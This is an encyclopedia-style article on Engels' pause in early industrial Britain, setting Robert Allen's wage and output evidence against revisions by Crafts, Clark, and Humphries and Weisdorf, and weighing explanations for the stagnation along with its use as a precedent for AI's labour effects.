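# Engels' pause: wage stagnation in early industrial Britain and its use as a precedent for AI

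## What Engels' pause is, and Allen's evidence for it

Engels' pause refers to the decades of the British industrial revolution when output per worker rose steadily but real wages hardly grew. The economic historian Robert Allen, whose figures popularised the term, reported in *Engels' pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 the real wage grew faster than output per worker, by 123 per cent against 90 per cent. Other historians dispute the figures for 1780 to 1840, which some economists cite as a warning about artificial intelligence.

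Allen retired from Oxford in 2013 and now holds a chair at New York University in Abu Dhabi. Nuffield College's *Bob Allen* page lists work on English farming, Soviet industrialisation and the world history of wages and prices. His *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income* (2005) described flat wages, rising output and a doubled profit rate between 1800 and 1840, but its title did not name the pattern. The name appeared in the title of a 2007 working paper, *Engel's pause: a pessimist's guide to the British Industrial Revolution*, with the apostrophe misplaced. Pessimists in the long debate over living standards in this period think workers gained little from the Industrial Revolution.

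Engels' pause is named after Friedrich Engels, whose book *The Condition of the Working-Class in England in 1844* came out in Germany in 1845. The book contrasted the growth of British industry with the condition of its workers. Britain imported under 5 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1770s and 528 million in 1841, and its iron output rose from 17,000 tons in 1740 to nearly 700,000 in 1834. Yet Engels described the workers as "destitute millions, who consume to-day what they earned yesterday". In the chapter on the great towns, he wrote that a man lucky enough to find a job earned barely enough to survive. He also cited an 1840 count of 5,566 working families in two Westminster parishes, three quarters of whom had a single room. Engels argued that because there were more workers than jobs, competition among them held pay close to the least they would live on.

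Allen's account owes less to Engels than the name suggests. Engels compiled no wage index, and he thought workers had become worse off, because in his telling the earlier cottage weavers had lived far better than their successors. Allen claims only that the average real wage barely changed. The two also differ on the years after the 1840s. In the 1892 English edition of his book, Engels reprinted an 1885 article in which he conceded that factory hands and members of the big trade unions had made lasting gains, but held that the great mass of workers were as badly off as ever. Allen's growth rates imply that the average real wage had by then risen by roughly three quarters since 1840, which is hard to reconcile with most workers having gained nothing.

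### The measures, in a country that bakes bread

Suppose a small country makes nothing but bread. Ten workers bake 1,000 loaves a year, so output per worker is 100 loaves. Each worker earns 60 loaves, which is the real wage. The landowner gets 200 loaves in rent, and the owner of the ovens gets the remaining 200 as profit. Workers get 600 of the 1,000 loaves, so labour's share is 60 per cent and capital's share is 20 per cent. If the ovens are worth 2,000 loaves, the profit rate (a year's profit divided by the value of the capital) is 10 per cent.

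Now someone finds a better way of baking. The same ten people, with ovens of the same value, bake 1,200 loaves, while pay and rent stay the same. Output per worker has risen by 20 per cent, but the real wage has not changed. The owner's profit has doubled to 400 loaves, and the profit rate has doubled to 20 per cent. The labour share is the real wage divided by output per worker, so it has fallen from 60/100 to 60/120, or from 60 to 50 per cent. No worker eats less bread than before, since the labour share can fall while wages stay the same.

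Real workers earn money, so a historian has to ask what the money bought. If a weaver's pay rises from 10 shillings a week to 15 while the price of food, fuel, rent and clothing also rises by half, the real wage has not changed. Unlike in the bread country, there are two ways to adjust pay for prices. Dividing pay by the cost of living gives real consumption earnings, the right measure of how workers lived. Dividing it by the price of everything the economy produces gives the real product wage, the right measure for the labour share, as Crafts (2020) stresses in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. The two measures can diverge because British workers bought a different mix of goods from the one British industry produced, which included cotton cloth for export. Allen used real consumption earnings for both purposes.

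### Where the wage and output figures come from

Allen relied for wages on Charles Feinstein, who compiled the average money earnings of British manual workers from 1770 and an index of retail prices in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). After adjusting for prices, unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life, Feinstein concluded that the standard of living of the average working-class family rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

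Allen kept Feinstein's earnings series but used a different price index and raised earnings by 14 per cent to cover all workers, including clerks, shopkeepers and farmers. Allen calls the effect of the new index small, though Crafts calculates that it raises wage growth between 1780 and 1840 from 12 to 18 per cent. Allen assumes the mark-up is the same in every year, so it doesn't alter the trend. If the earnings of better-paid workers grew faster than those of manual workers, labour as a whole did better than the series implies. To support the mark-up, Allen cites earlier research that found relative pay steady. He also compares the 759,000 salaried and self-employed people implied by his assumed proportions for 1801 with the 786,000 in a contemporary survey of incomes.

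The output figures are based on an index that Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley published in 1992, which has estimates for only five years: 1760, 1780, 1801, 1831 and 1860. Allen filled in the years between by interpolation, and he admits that the result is smoother than history was. The famous comparison ends in 1840, so its final output figure is interpolated. When Crafts redid the calculation from the same sources, he found that output per worker rose by 39 per cent between 1780 and 1840, rather than Allen's 46 per cent.

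Allen noted in 2005 that each major revision since the 1950s had lowered the estimated growth of output, so he did not pick a fast-growing series to make his point. Crafts estimates that using Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's older figures would have widened the gap between output growth and wage growth in 1800 to 1830 by about one percentage point a year. But successive revisions also lowered the wage series, which widened the gap.

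Allen did not adjust the output series for hours worked. Hans-Joachim Voth has argued that the working year grew longer in this period, and Allen says that some of the measured rise in productivity may therefore have come from people working more. If so, workers were putting in extra days for roughly the same real pay.

The first two columns of figures below are Allen's growth rates, and the last two are the total growth those rates imply over each period.

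| Period | Output per worker, a year | Real wage, a year | Output per worker, whole period | Real wage, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% | 11% | 17% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% | 21% | 0% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% | 40% | 29% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% | 51% | 89% |

Allen calls the second row the heart of the pause, thirty years in which output grew faster and wages did not grow. From 1830 wages rose again but more slowly than output, with most of the shortfall early in the period. After 1860 they grew faster than output. Over the whole 140 years, output per worker and the real wage both rose to about 2.8 times their starting levels, so on these figures workers did catch up around 1900, after everyone who had been working in 1800 had died.

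The same rates, applied to 1780 to 1840, give increases of roughly 42 per cent for output and 18 per cent for wages. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over longer periods, but it suggests that the figures of 46 and 12 per cent are the most dramatic version of Allen's evidence.

The table also shows why writers date the pause differently. The pause is barely visible before 1800, because wages grew slightly faster than output. In 2005 Allen therefore placed the rise in inequality between 1800 and 1840, but his main comparison in 2009 starts in 1780. The economics blog Conversable Economist dates the pause to the first half of the nineteenth century. From here on, Engels' pause means the period from about 1780 to 1840, with its core from 1800 to 1830.

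### Who received the rest

Output grew while wages did not, and Allen wrote in 2005 that the extra output "accrued to someone as income–and it wasn't workers". In the 2009 article, he estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century to around half in the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its old level by about 1900. Capital's share rose from about 20 per cent to over 40. Landowners' share also fell, because rents rose more slowly than national income.

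The headline numbers do not quite fit that account. The labour share is the real wage divided by output per worker, so a 12 per cent rise in wages and a 46 per cent rise in output per worker would have cut a share of 60 per cent to 46 per cent. With Crafts's corrected figures of 18 and 39 per cent, the share falls to 51 per cent, which is much nearer to what Allen reports. The levels of the shares are also less certain than the direction of change. For the growth model in the same article, Allen set labour's share at 68 per cent in 1770 and 58 per cent in 1860, and capital's at 10 and 32 per cent. Labour's share again falls by ten points, but capital's now triples.

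Allen estimates that the profit rate was near 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century, reached 15 per cent early in the nineteenth and passed 20 per cent by the middle of it, then stayed roughly level until the First World War. His measure of profit includes the income of family firms after a deduction for the owner's own labour, the reward for business skill, the return on housing and, from about 1840, railway earnings.

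Allen had no direct record of most of this income. He multiplied the average wage by the number of people at work to get the wage bill, and rent per acre by the cultivated land to get total rent. He then subtracted both from national output and called the remainder profits. This remainder is known as a residual, and every mistake in the other figures ends up in it. In the bread country after the improvement, output is 1,200 loaves and profit is 400. Overestimating output by 5 per cent would raise the profit estimate to 460 loaves, which is 15 per cent too high. Underestimating wages by 10 per cent would produce the same error.

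Errors in the wage series distort capital's share most at the start of the period, when profits were small. If labour's true share was 60 per cent of income and capital's was 20, a wage series 10 per cent too low would shift six points of national income from labour to capital, raising capital's measured share to 26 per cent. Allen derived the falling labour share, the rising capital share and the rising profit rate from the same wage and output series, with help from figures for rent and the capital stock, so they are not three separate pieces of evidence for the pause.

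A better test needs a separate measure of profits. Deane and Cole had estimated property income in current prices, mainly from tax records, and the profit rate Allen calculated from their figures closely followed the first one. Labour's share of income in current prices also fell, though only from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. Interest rates can't be used as a check because they were regulated too heavily to rise with the demand for capital.

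Allen also used the accounts of individual firms. Harley's figures for cotton imply returns of 9 to 13 per cent, after depreciation, in the decades around 1800, and Pat Hudson's for wool and worsted firms are 12 to 16 per cent in the 1850s. These figures cover different trades and use different definitions, but together they suggest a rise of about three percentage points, which is far less than a doubling. Allen raises the later figure above 20 per cent by pointing out that about half of a wool firm's capital was trade credit, and that the return on its buildings and machines must have been higher than the return on its total capital.

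## Economic historians who dispute the figures

Allen calculated profits as whatever was left of national output after wages and rent, so his estimate of profits is too high if wages grew faster, or output more slowly, than his figures show. Gregory Clark, who has traced English wages back to the thirteenth century, argues that both happened. Crafts reports that real consumption earnings grew by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840 on Clark's figures, compared with 12 per cent on Allen's. Output per worker grew by 39 per cent over the same years on Crafts's correction, which is less than the growth in earnings that Clark found.

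### Clark's prices and national accounts

According to Allen, Clark found faster wage growth because he used a new index of consumer prices. If the cost of living rose less than Feinstein thought, the same money pay bought more. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen compared the weights and price series in the two indices, accepting some of Clark's changes and rejecting many others. He then combined what he judged the best parts of each into a third index, which gave wage growth close to Feinstein's. Crafts's figure of 18 per cent for 1780 to 1840 is based on this third index. A supporter of Clark could contest Allen's choice of components, and a different choice could give wage growth further from Feinstein's.

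Allen also replies that Clark's wages show a pause too, and that using them would weaken the shift of income away from labour but not reverse it. He was answering Clark's earlier work, though. The rise of 46.5 per cent in sixty years, which seems to leave little room for a pause, comes from estimates that Clark published in 2010. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, found no trend in builders' real wages before 1800. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of English productivity since 1250, use Clark's builders' wages and find that they fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, then rose sharply. With Feinstein's or Allen's wages, the stagnation lasts a few decades longer. The pause in Clark's wages therefore came mainly before 1800, and builders' pay was already rising in the three decades that Allen calls the heart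 of the pause.

The other half of Clark's case is that output grew more slowly. He estimated national income by adding together employment times the average wage, cultivated land times the average rent, and capital times its rate of return. His total for the middle of the nineteenth century fell short of Deane and Cole's. He accepted their figure, so he raised his totals for earlier years by the same proportion. That made national income in 1801 much larger than Deane and Cole had thought, which left less growth afterwards. Output per person rises by only 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860 in Clark's estimates, compared with 73 per cent in Crafts's earlier ones.

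Deane and Cole relied on tax returns for property income. Clark thought they had underestimated tax evasion in 1801, because rents in the Charity Commission's records implied more taxable land and housing than the tax assessments did. Allen answers that the Charity Commission rents come from new lettings. Prices were rising during the wars with France, so a tenant who signed a lease in 1801 paid more than one who had signed ten years earlier, and new rents overstate the average. He supports this by comparing Clark's index of house rents with Feinstein's, which covers all assessed property. Both rise by almost the same amount between 1770 and 1860, but Clark's rises first and is much higher around 1800, as one would expect if rents rise on new leases before old ones.

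Allen adds that three estimates of national income made at the time, £204 million, £241 million and £243 million, fall on either side of Deane and Cole's £232 million. This is weaker evidence, because the new income tax had prompted the estimates and the estimators may have relied on the same tax returns. He also objects that Clark's output figures imply that productivity grew only in textiles, although studies have found gains in iron, canals, shipping and farming too. Allen has the stronger argument on output, but the wage dispute is closer because it depends on which price series one trusts.

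### Workers hired by the year

Many historical wage series start from a labourer's day rate, which historians multiply by an assumed number of working days, usually 250, to get a yearly income. If people worked 300 days, that method underestimates their income. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the problem by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men hired by the year in England between 1260 and 1850. In their series, real income rose by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840.

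Employers usually gave these workers board and lodging as well as cash. Humphries and Weisdorf valued the board and lodging at the cost of a fixed basket of goods, with 2,500 calories of food a day and allowances for linen, lighting, fuel and rent. They then divided total pay by the cost of the same basket. Board and lodging therefore always counts as one basket, and all the measured growth comes from cash, which made up about 70 per cent of pay by 1850. If employers began to serve better or worse food, the series would not show the change. As a check, Humphries and Weisdorf compared the value of the basket with the sums paid to workers who received money in place of board, and the two were fairly close.

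Humphries and Weisdorf used the same data to estimate the length of the working year. Suppose a farm servant's cash and keep are worth £30 a year, and a day labourer earns 2 shillings a day. There were 20 shillings in a pound, so the labourer has to work 300 days to earn as much as the servant. If workers could move freely between the two kinds of job, annual earnings in each would tend to even out, and 300 days is a fair estimate of the labourer's year. They compared their annual payments with Clark's day wages in this way and found that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Voth's evidence from court records, which is independent of wages, points to as many as 330 days.

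Workers may not have moved so freely. Day labourers risked finding no work, and may have needed higher pay to accept that risk. Humphries and Weisdorf tried assuming that day labourers were paid 5 per cent more than annual workers after 1700, which made little difference to the trend in incomes.

Working more days raises a labourer's income without raising his daily pay. At 2 shillings a day, a labourer who goes from 250 days a year to 300 raises his income from £25 to £30, or by 20 per cent. His family can buy more, but he has given up fifty days of rest, and each day's work buys no more than before. Humphries and Weisdorf acknowledge that workers probably worked longer years in exchange for their gains, and leave open whether they chose this or were forced into it. Pay for a day's work is the better measure of whether new machines made labour more valuable, and it rose by less than 35 per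 cent if the working year was still lengthening after 1780.

This problem affects the labour share less, because extra days of work raise both annual output and annual wages. The ratio between them is sound as long as both cover the same days. Humphries and Weisdorf describe Allen's stagnant wages as day rates multiplied to give annual figures. Crafts points out that Feinstein's series, which Allen used, measures earnings instead of wage rates, so Humphries and Weisdorf's criticism is more damaging to series like Clark's than to Allen's.

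Humphries and Weisdorf also estimated labour's share of national income, which fell from over 80 per cent in the late sixteenth century to below 60 per cent in early industrialisation and then recovered to about 65. Their data show only changes in the share, so they followed Allen in setting its level in 1800 at 60 per cent. The match between their level and his therefore doesn't confirm either. Crafts uses 55.8 per cent for 1800, the average for the 1790s in Allen's own dataset, which would lower their final figure from 65 to about 60. With either starting point, the share rises after 1800, whereas Allen has it falling. Humphries and Weisdorf still see some truth in Engels' pause, because labour's share was at its lowest in six centuries during industrialisation.

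### The same wages with a different price index

Crafts, whose revision appeared in *Oxford Economic Papers* in 2022, sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of either Clark or Humphries and Weisdorf, though he doesn't explain why. He kept the money earnings Allen had used but took the national accounts from a reconstruction of British output that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015. If labour's share holds up even with the pessimists' wage data, the objection to Allen no longer depends on which wage series is right.

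The new accounts barely alter the growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1840, which comes to 38 per cent, but they do change its timing. Between 1800 and 1830 output per worker grew by 0.31 per cent a year, about half of Allen's 0.63, while real consumption earnings grew by 0.15 per cent a year instead of not growing at all. The gap between output and earnings growth that defines the pause therefore falls from 0.63 percentage points a year to 0.16.

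The accounts also include a GDP deflator, a yearly index of the prices of everything Britain produced, which Allen lacked in 2009. Crafts used it to calculate real product wages, the measure suited to the labour share. He set each series at 100 in 1770, and the levels for 1800 and 1840 are enough to calculate how labour's share changed.

| 1770 = 100 | 1800 | 1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 113.8 | 143.9 |
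| Real product wage | 104.2 | 139.8 |
| Real consumption earnings | 109.3 | 127.1 |

Labour's share in 1840 is its share in 1800, multiplied by the growth of wages and divided by the growth of output per worker. Starting from 55.8 per cent, the two kinds of real wage give:

- with real product wages, 55.8 × (139.8 ÷ 104.2) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 59.2 per cent
- with real consumption earnings, 55.8 × (127.1 ÷ 109.3) ÷ (143.9 ÷ 113.8) = 51.3 per cent

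Both lines use the same money wages, output and starting share. They differ only in the price index, which is enough to turn a three-point rise in labour's share into a fall of more than four points. Allen's 2009 estimates put the share at 49 per cent in the 1840s, ten points below Crafts's figure, and the choice of index accounts for about eight points of that gap.

The two indices diverged because machines made cotton cloth cheap while food stayed expensive. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars kept food prices high at first, and then the Corn Laws did so by restricting grain imports until 1846. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44 per cent between 1801 and 1840. Over roughly the same period, the cost of living rose by about 15 per cent relative to the GDP deflator.

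If a mill pays a spinner the same money wage while the price of its yarn falls by a fifth, the wage is worth a quarter more yarn, so the real product wage rises by 25 per cent. If the price of bread has not changed, the spinner can buy no more of it, and real consumption earnings stay the same. The gain goes to whoever buys the cheaper yarn, often a customer abroad, rather than to the mill owner. Allen calculated the labour share from consumption earnings, so his method would count this gain as extra profit.

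Allen had partly anticipated this objection. He found that labour's share fell from 50 to 45 per cent in current prices, a calculation that needs no price index, and concluded that relative prices could not explain the whole shift. But his figure for money income in 1801 came from Deane and Cole, with Feinstein's wages substituted for theirs, so it depends on the tax returns that Clark had questioned. If true income in 1801 was 11 per cent higher and the wage bill was the same, labour's share was already 45 per cent and did not fall. The argument over tax evasion therefore matters for Crafts's revision as well.

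Clark, in turn, disputes Crafts's accounts, arguing in *Growth or stagnation?* that English farm output grew much less than Broadberry and colleagues estimate. The article covers 1200 to 1800, so it bears mostly on the centuries before the pause. Crafts's labour share also fluctuates, from 59.2 per cent in 1840 to 65.3 in 1850 and 60.2 in 1860, so differences of a few points between single years shouldn't carry much weight.

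### Landowners, capitalists and Allen's later tables

Allen himself provides some of the best support for Crafts. His *Class structure and inequality during the industrial revolution* (2018) reworked the social tables of England and Wales, in which writers of the time estimated how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. In the shares that Crafts reports from this work, labour received 56.6 per cent of income in both 1798 and 1846. Capital's share rose by 7.8 percentage points, from 25.4 to 33.2 per cent, and landowners' share fell by the same amount, from 18.0 to 10.2 per cent.

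This evidence doesn't depend on a price index or on calculating profits as what remains after wages. Because it covers only two dates, it can't rule out a dip in labour's share in the 1820s that had gone by 1846. But Allen's 2009 series puts labour's share still below 50 per cent throughout the 1840s, so the two estimates can't both be right.

The social tables also cast doubt on the fixed 14 per cent mark-up for better-paid workers in Allen's 2009 wage series. Lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846, while the working-class share hardly changed. If lower-middle-class workers earned more than manual workers, the mark-up should have risen, and Allen's series understates how much labour as a whole had gained by the 1840s.

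Crafts finds a similar transfer from land to capital over a longer period. Between 1770 and 1860 profits rose from 17.2 to 31.3 per cent of national income, rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5, and wages barely changed, from 61.0 to 60.2. He calls this a redistribution between "vieux riche and nouveau riche". Labour's share fell in the late eighteenth century, from 61.0 per cent in 1770 to 55.8 in 1800, and Crafts suggests that the name Engels' pause fits those years better. The profit rate still rises on his figures, but only from 9.8 per cent in 1770 to 16.9 in 1860, and almost all of the increase up to 1840 came before 1800. That is closer to the modest rise in the accounts of cotton and wool firms than Allen's estimate of over 20 per cent is.

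### Crafts's verdict on the AI comparison

Crafts calls it "misguided" to look to the Industrial Revolution for a precedent for traumatic shocks from labour-saving technology, because labour's share of income did not fall much and the technology raised productivity slowly. He estimates that growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour, capital and land, was about 0.4 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, compared with Allen's figure of 0.69. Steam engines added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker in those decades. Their largest contribution came after 1850, nearly a century after James Watt's patent of 1769.

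A newer estimate of productivity supports the same conclusion. In a 2025 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Bouscasse and colleagues inferred productivity from wages and population. They reasoned that if wages hold steady while the number of workers grows, productivity must be rising. They estimate that it grew 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860, or about 0.5 per cent a year. This assumes that land became less important in production as coal replaced firewood and draught animals, and without that assumption their estimate is 16 per cent a decade. With Humphries and Weisdorf's longer working years, it is 6 per cent. They accept that wages stalled, but attribute this to population growth instead of a shift of income to capitalists.

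Crafts's verdict is convincing against the claim that owners of machines took income from workers in general, but less convincing as a reason to ignore the episode, because workers' living standards did lag. On his figures, real consumption earnings rose by 27 per cent between 1770 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 44 per cent. He also accepts that mechanisation devastated some groups, such as the handloom weavers. His figures do show a shorter lag than Allen's. By 1850 earnings were 49 per cent above their 1770 level and output per worker was 54 per cent above, so workers had nearly caught up half a century earlier than they do in Allen's series.

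The rival estimates appear below. Crafts's figure of 21 per cent for real consumption earnings comes from five-year averages. Elsewhere he gives 18 per cent for the same series.

| Estimate | Real earnings, 1780–1840 | Output per worker, 1780–1840 | Labour's share, about 1800 | Labour's share, 1840s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, 2009 | 12% | 46% | 55.8% | 49.0% |
| Clark | 46.5% | – | 57.7% | 64.5% |
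| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | – | 60% (set from Allen) | about 65% |
| Crafts, consumption earnings | 21% | 38% | 55.8% | 51.3% |
| Crafts, product wages | 44% | 38% | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| Allen, social tables | – | – | 56.6% | 56.6% |

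## Why wages stalled and then rose

Even on Crafts's figures, British workers' living standards trailed output per worker for decades and had not quite caught up by 1850. Some economists blame a shortage of capital, while others blame expensive food, population growth, competition from machines or workers' lack of bargaining power. Any of these could have held wages down, so it helps to ask how each would have let wages rise again.

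### Allen's model of scarce capital

Allen adapted the growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. In Allen's version, output depends on labour, capital and land, and better technology is labour-augmenting, meaning that it has the same effect on output as adding workers. The wage equals the extra output that one more worker would produce, and the returns to capital and land are set in the same way. Each year investment adds to the capital stock and wear removes 2.4 per cent of it.

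In Allen's model, only the owners of capital and land save, whereas in Solow's the whole country saves a fixed fraction of its income. Allen made this change because household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing. He estimated that capitalists saved 19.6 per cent of their income and landowners 13.8 per cent. Moving income from wages to profits therefore raises investment.

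The pause begins when labour-augmenting progress speeds up, from 0.4 per cent a year before 1801 to 1.3 per cent in the three decades after. Effective labour (the number of workers multiplied by how much each can do) outgrows the capital stock. Capital becomes scarce, its return rises and profits take a larger share of income. Capitalists still save about a fifth of what they earn, but they earn more, so investment grows. By mid-century, capital is growing as fast as effective labour, and from then on wages rise with productivity.

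This only works if capital and labour are poor substitutes. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one replaces the other. At an elasticity of 0.2, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of capital leads firms to use only about 2 per cent more capital per worker. Allen's production function implies a value of about 0.2 in 1810, and he gives two reasons for the low value. Much investment went into housing and infrastructure, which each new town worker needed in roughly fixed amounts. Most industries also had little choice of technique. In the 1760s English weavers used much the same looms as Indian weavers, although English wages were far higher.

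The bread country can illustrate the mechanism, with a simpler production function than Allen's and no landowner. Ten workers earn 60 loaves each and the oven owner gets 200, so output is 800 loaves and capital's share is 25 per cent. Call effective labour E and capital K, and let both start at 1. With an elasticity of 0.2,

output = 800 × (0.75 × E^−4 + 0.25 × K^−4)^(−1/4)

Now the ten workers learn to do the work of eleven, so E rises to 1.1.

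| | Output | Wage | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 60 | 200 |
| Effective labour up 10%, same ovens | 856 | 57.5 | 281 |
| Ovens also up 10% | 880 | 66 | 220 |
| Elasticity of 2, effective labour up 10%, same ovens | 860 | 65.2 | 207 |

In the second row, output rises by 7 per cent but the wage falls by 4 per cent. The ovens have become the bottleneck, so another baker would add few loaves and the owner can pay less. Profit rises by 40 per cent. Once the owner has built 10 per cent more ovens, output and the wage are both 10 per cent higher than at the start. In the last row, where ovens and bakers can easily replace each other, the wage rises by about 9 per cent without any new ovens.

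*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) shows that labour-augmenting progress raises the demand for labour as long as the elasticity of substitution is greater than capital's share of income. In the bakers' example the elasticity is 0.2 and capital's share is 0.25, so the wage falls. The paper cites modern American estimates of 0.4 to 0.7 for firms and uses 0.8 for whole industries. At 0.8 the bakers' wage would have risen by almost 7 per cent. Allen's simulated wage stalls instead of falling because Britain's capital stock kept growing.

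### How much a good fit proves

Allen inferred the low elasticity of 0.2 indirectly, from how the shares of income going to labour, capital and land changed between 1770 and 1860. He chose the parameters of his production function to match the shares in those two years. He also adjusted the rate of technical progress until the model's output equalled recorded output in each benchmark year, so the close match for output is automatic.

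Wages and profits are a better test of the model. It reproduces the flat wage and its later rise, the doubling of the profit rate, and the timing of the changes in income shares between 1770 and 1860. It also follows the broad trends from 1860 to 1913, which Allen did not use to set the shares. The errors are larger for these later years because the model leaves out foreign trade, emigration and investment abroad.

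Allen then used the model to compare Marx, who blamed technology for stagnant wages, with Malthus, who blamed population growth. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. When he removed population growth instead, wages rose almost in step with output per worker and the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to equip and house so many new workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising. Allen concludes that the pause needed both faster technical progress and a growing population, and that it ended when the capital stock caught up.

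These simulations depend on accurate income shares, and Allen's starting point looks odd compared with the other estimates. The table gives shares of national income in per cent. All rows but the first come from Crafts, who reports the other historians' figures alongside his own.

| Estimate | Labour, about 1770 | Labour, about 1860 | Capital, about 1770 | Capital, about 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
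| Allen, used in the model | 68 | 58 | 10 | 32 |
| Allen, 2009 series | 56.5 | 44.4 | 21.8 | 47.1 |
| Allen, social tables (1759 and 1867) | 59.1 | 55.1 | 14.3 | 38.6 |
| Clark | 58.4 | 65.1 | 21.5 | 27.2 |
| Crafts | 61.0 | 60.2 | 17.2 | 31.3 |

The model's shares are close to Crafts's for 1860, but for 1770 Allen gave labour 68 per cent, at least seven points more than any other row, including the one from his own dataset. If labour's share went only from 61 to 60 per cent, most of the fall he built into the model never happened. In a two-input economy like the bread country, if labour's share holds steady while effective labour outgrows capital, the elasticity is one and wages keep pace with output per worker.

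Allen also refitted the model to Clark's wages, and it fit them almost as well. He takes this to show that his explanation is robust. But if the model can fit two different wage histories, its fit is weak evidence for either.

Allen's explanation also requires technical progress to have accelerated around 1800, which is doubtful. On Crafts's main estimates, total factor productivity grew by 0.32 per cent a year in 1770–1800 and 0.38 per cent in 1800–1830, only a slight increase. The larger acceleration, to 0.64 per cent, came after 1830, just as wages began to rise. A second method, based on wages, profits and rents, shows a larger increase after 1800, from 0.35 to 0.54 per cent.

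Investment rose from about 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. A shift of income to capitalists could explain part of this rise, but how much depends on the estimates of income shares. If capital's share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent while landowners' share halves from 20 to 10, Allen's saving rates raise investment from 6.7 to 9.2 per cent of income, a good part of the increase. With Crafts's shares, the same rates raise it only from 6.4 per cent in 1770 to 7.3 per cent in 1860, because capitalists gained mainly at the expense of landowners, who also saved. Most of the rise would then need another explanation, such as capitalists deciding to save more.

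Allen's claim about the capital stock itself is better supported. In Crafts's growth accounts, capital grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 2.9 per cent between 1830 and 1860, while labour grew by 1.3 per cent in both periods. Capital per worker therefore began to grow much faster at about the same time as wages. This is consistent with a capital shortage that eased after 1830, whether or not rising inequality funded the new capital.

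### Dear food and a growing population

An older explanation attributes the pause to bad luck, with poor harvests, war and the Corn Laws keeping food expensive. Allen credits the argument about the war years to Joel Mokyr and Eugene Savin, and the one about the Corn Laws to Jeffrey Williamson. On this view, the pause ended when food became cheap, first through the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 and then, after 1870, through imports of American grain.

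Allen suggests that such events were incidental, because his model reproduces the stagnation without them. That conclusion is premature, because his model economy produces a single good, so food can't become more expensive relative to cloth. The gap between what workers produced and what their pay would buy is an important part of Crafts's revision.

High food prices help to explain why workers fell behind, but they explain the recovery less well. Crafts's figures show real consumption earnings rising by only 2 per cent in the 1820s, after the wars had ended, and then by 17 per cent between 1840 and 1850, the decade when the Corn Laws were repealed. But the real product wage rose by 18 per cent between 1840 and 1850, so something other than cheap food was raising wages. If cheap food had been the main cause, consumption earnings should have risen faster than the product wage, because food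 made up a larger share of a worker's budget than of national output.

Population growth may have held wages down more. It rose from 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 to 1.13 per cent between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites estimates that the pre-industrial economy could absorb a little under 0.5 per cent a year without wages falling. By 1820 Britain had about 35 per cent more people than it would have had at that rate. Crafts calculates that in earlier centuries this excess would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, they rose by 12 per cent between 1770 and 1820.

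This account, which Bouscasse and colleagues also favour, does not depend on a transfer of income to capitalists. The workforce grew as fast after 1830 as before, so if the account is right, the pause ended because productivity and capital began to grow faster.

### Surplus labour and the handloom weavers

In 1954 the economist Arthur Lewis proposed a model of poor countries in which wages also stall before they rise. More people work in farming than it needs, and they share a subsistence income. Industry can hire as many of them as it needs at a wage near subsistence, so profits grow while wages stay flat. Capitalists reinvest the profits, and wages rise only after industry has absorbed the surplus workers.

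Allen borrowed Lewis's idea that profits finance growth but rejected his assumption of surplus labour. Only 36 per cent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in the countries Lewis had in mind. The poor law paid men to stay in the countryside, and Allen denies that the enclosure of common fields by Act of Parliament drove workers off the land. British wages were also among the highest in Europe and Asia, which is hard to reconcile with a wage fixed at subsistence.

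In *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions* (2016), Allen argues that machines destroyed one hand trade after another and that the displaced workers crowded into other jobs, limiting wage growth there. In his account, average wages could not rise until the handicraft sector had gone, which took decades because the sector was so large. This resembles Lewis's model, except that the surplus labour comes from cottage industry instead of farming. It also differs from Allen's 2009 article, in which the pause ends when capital catches up with technology.

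Machines replaced hand spinning first. Women who spun at home earned 12 pence a day in 1770 and 5 pence by 1795, and most lived in country districts with little other work. Cheap machine-spun yarn meanwhile created a boom in handloom weaving. Crafts reports that the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805 (a pound was then 240 pence), and was back at 75 pence by 1830.

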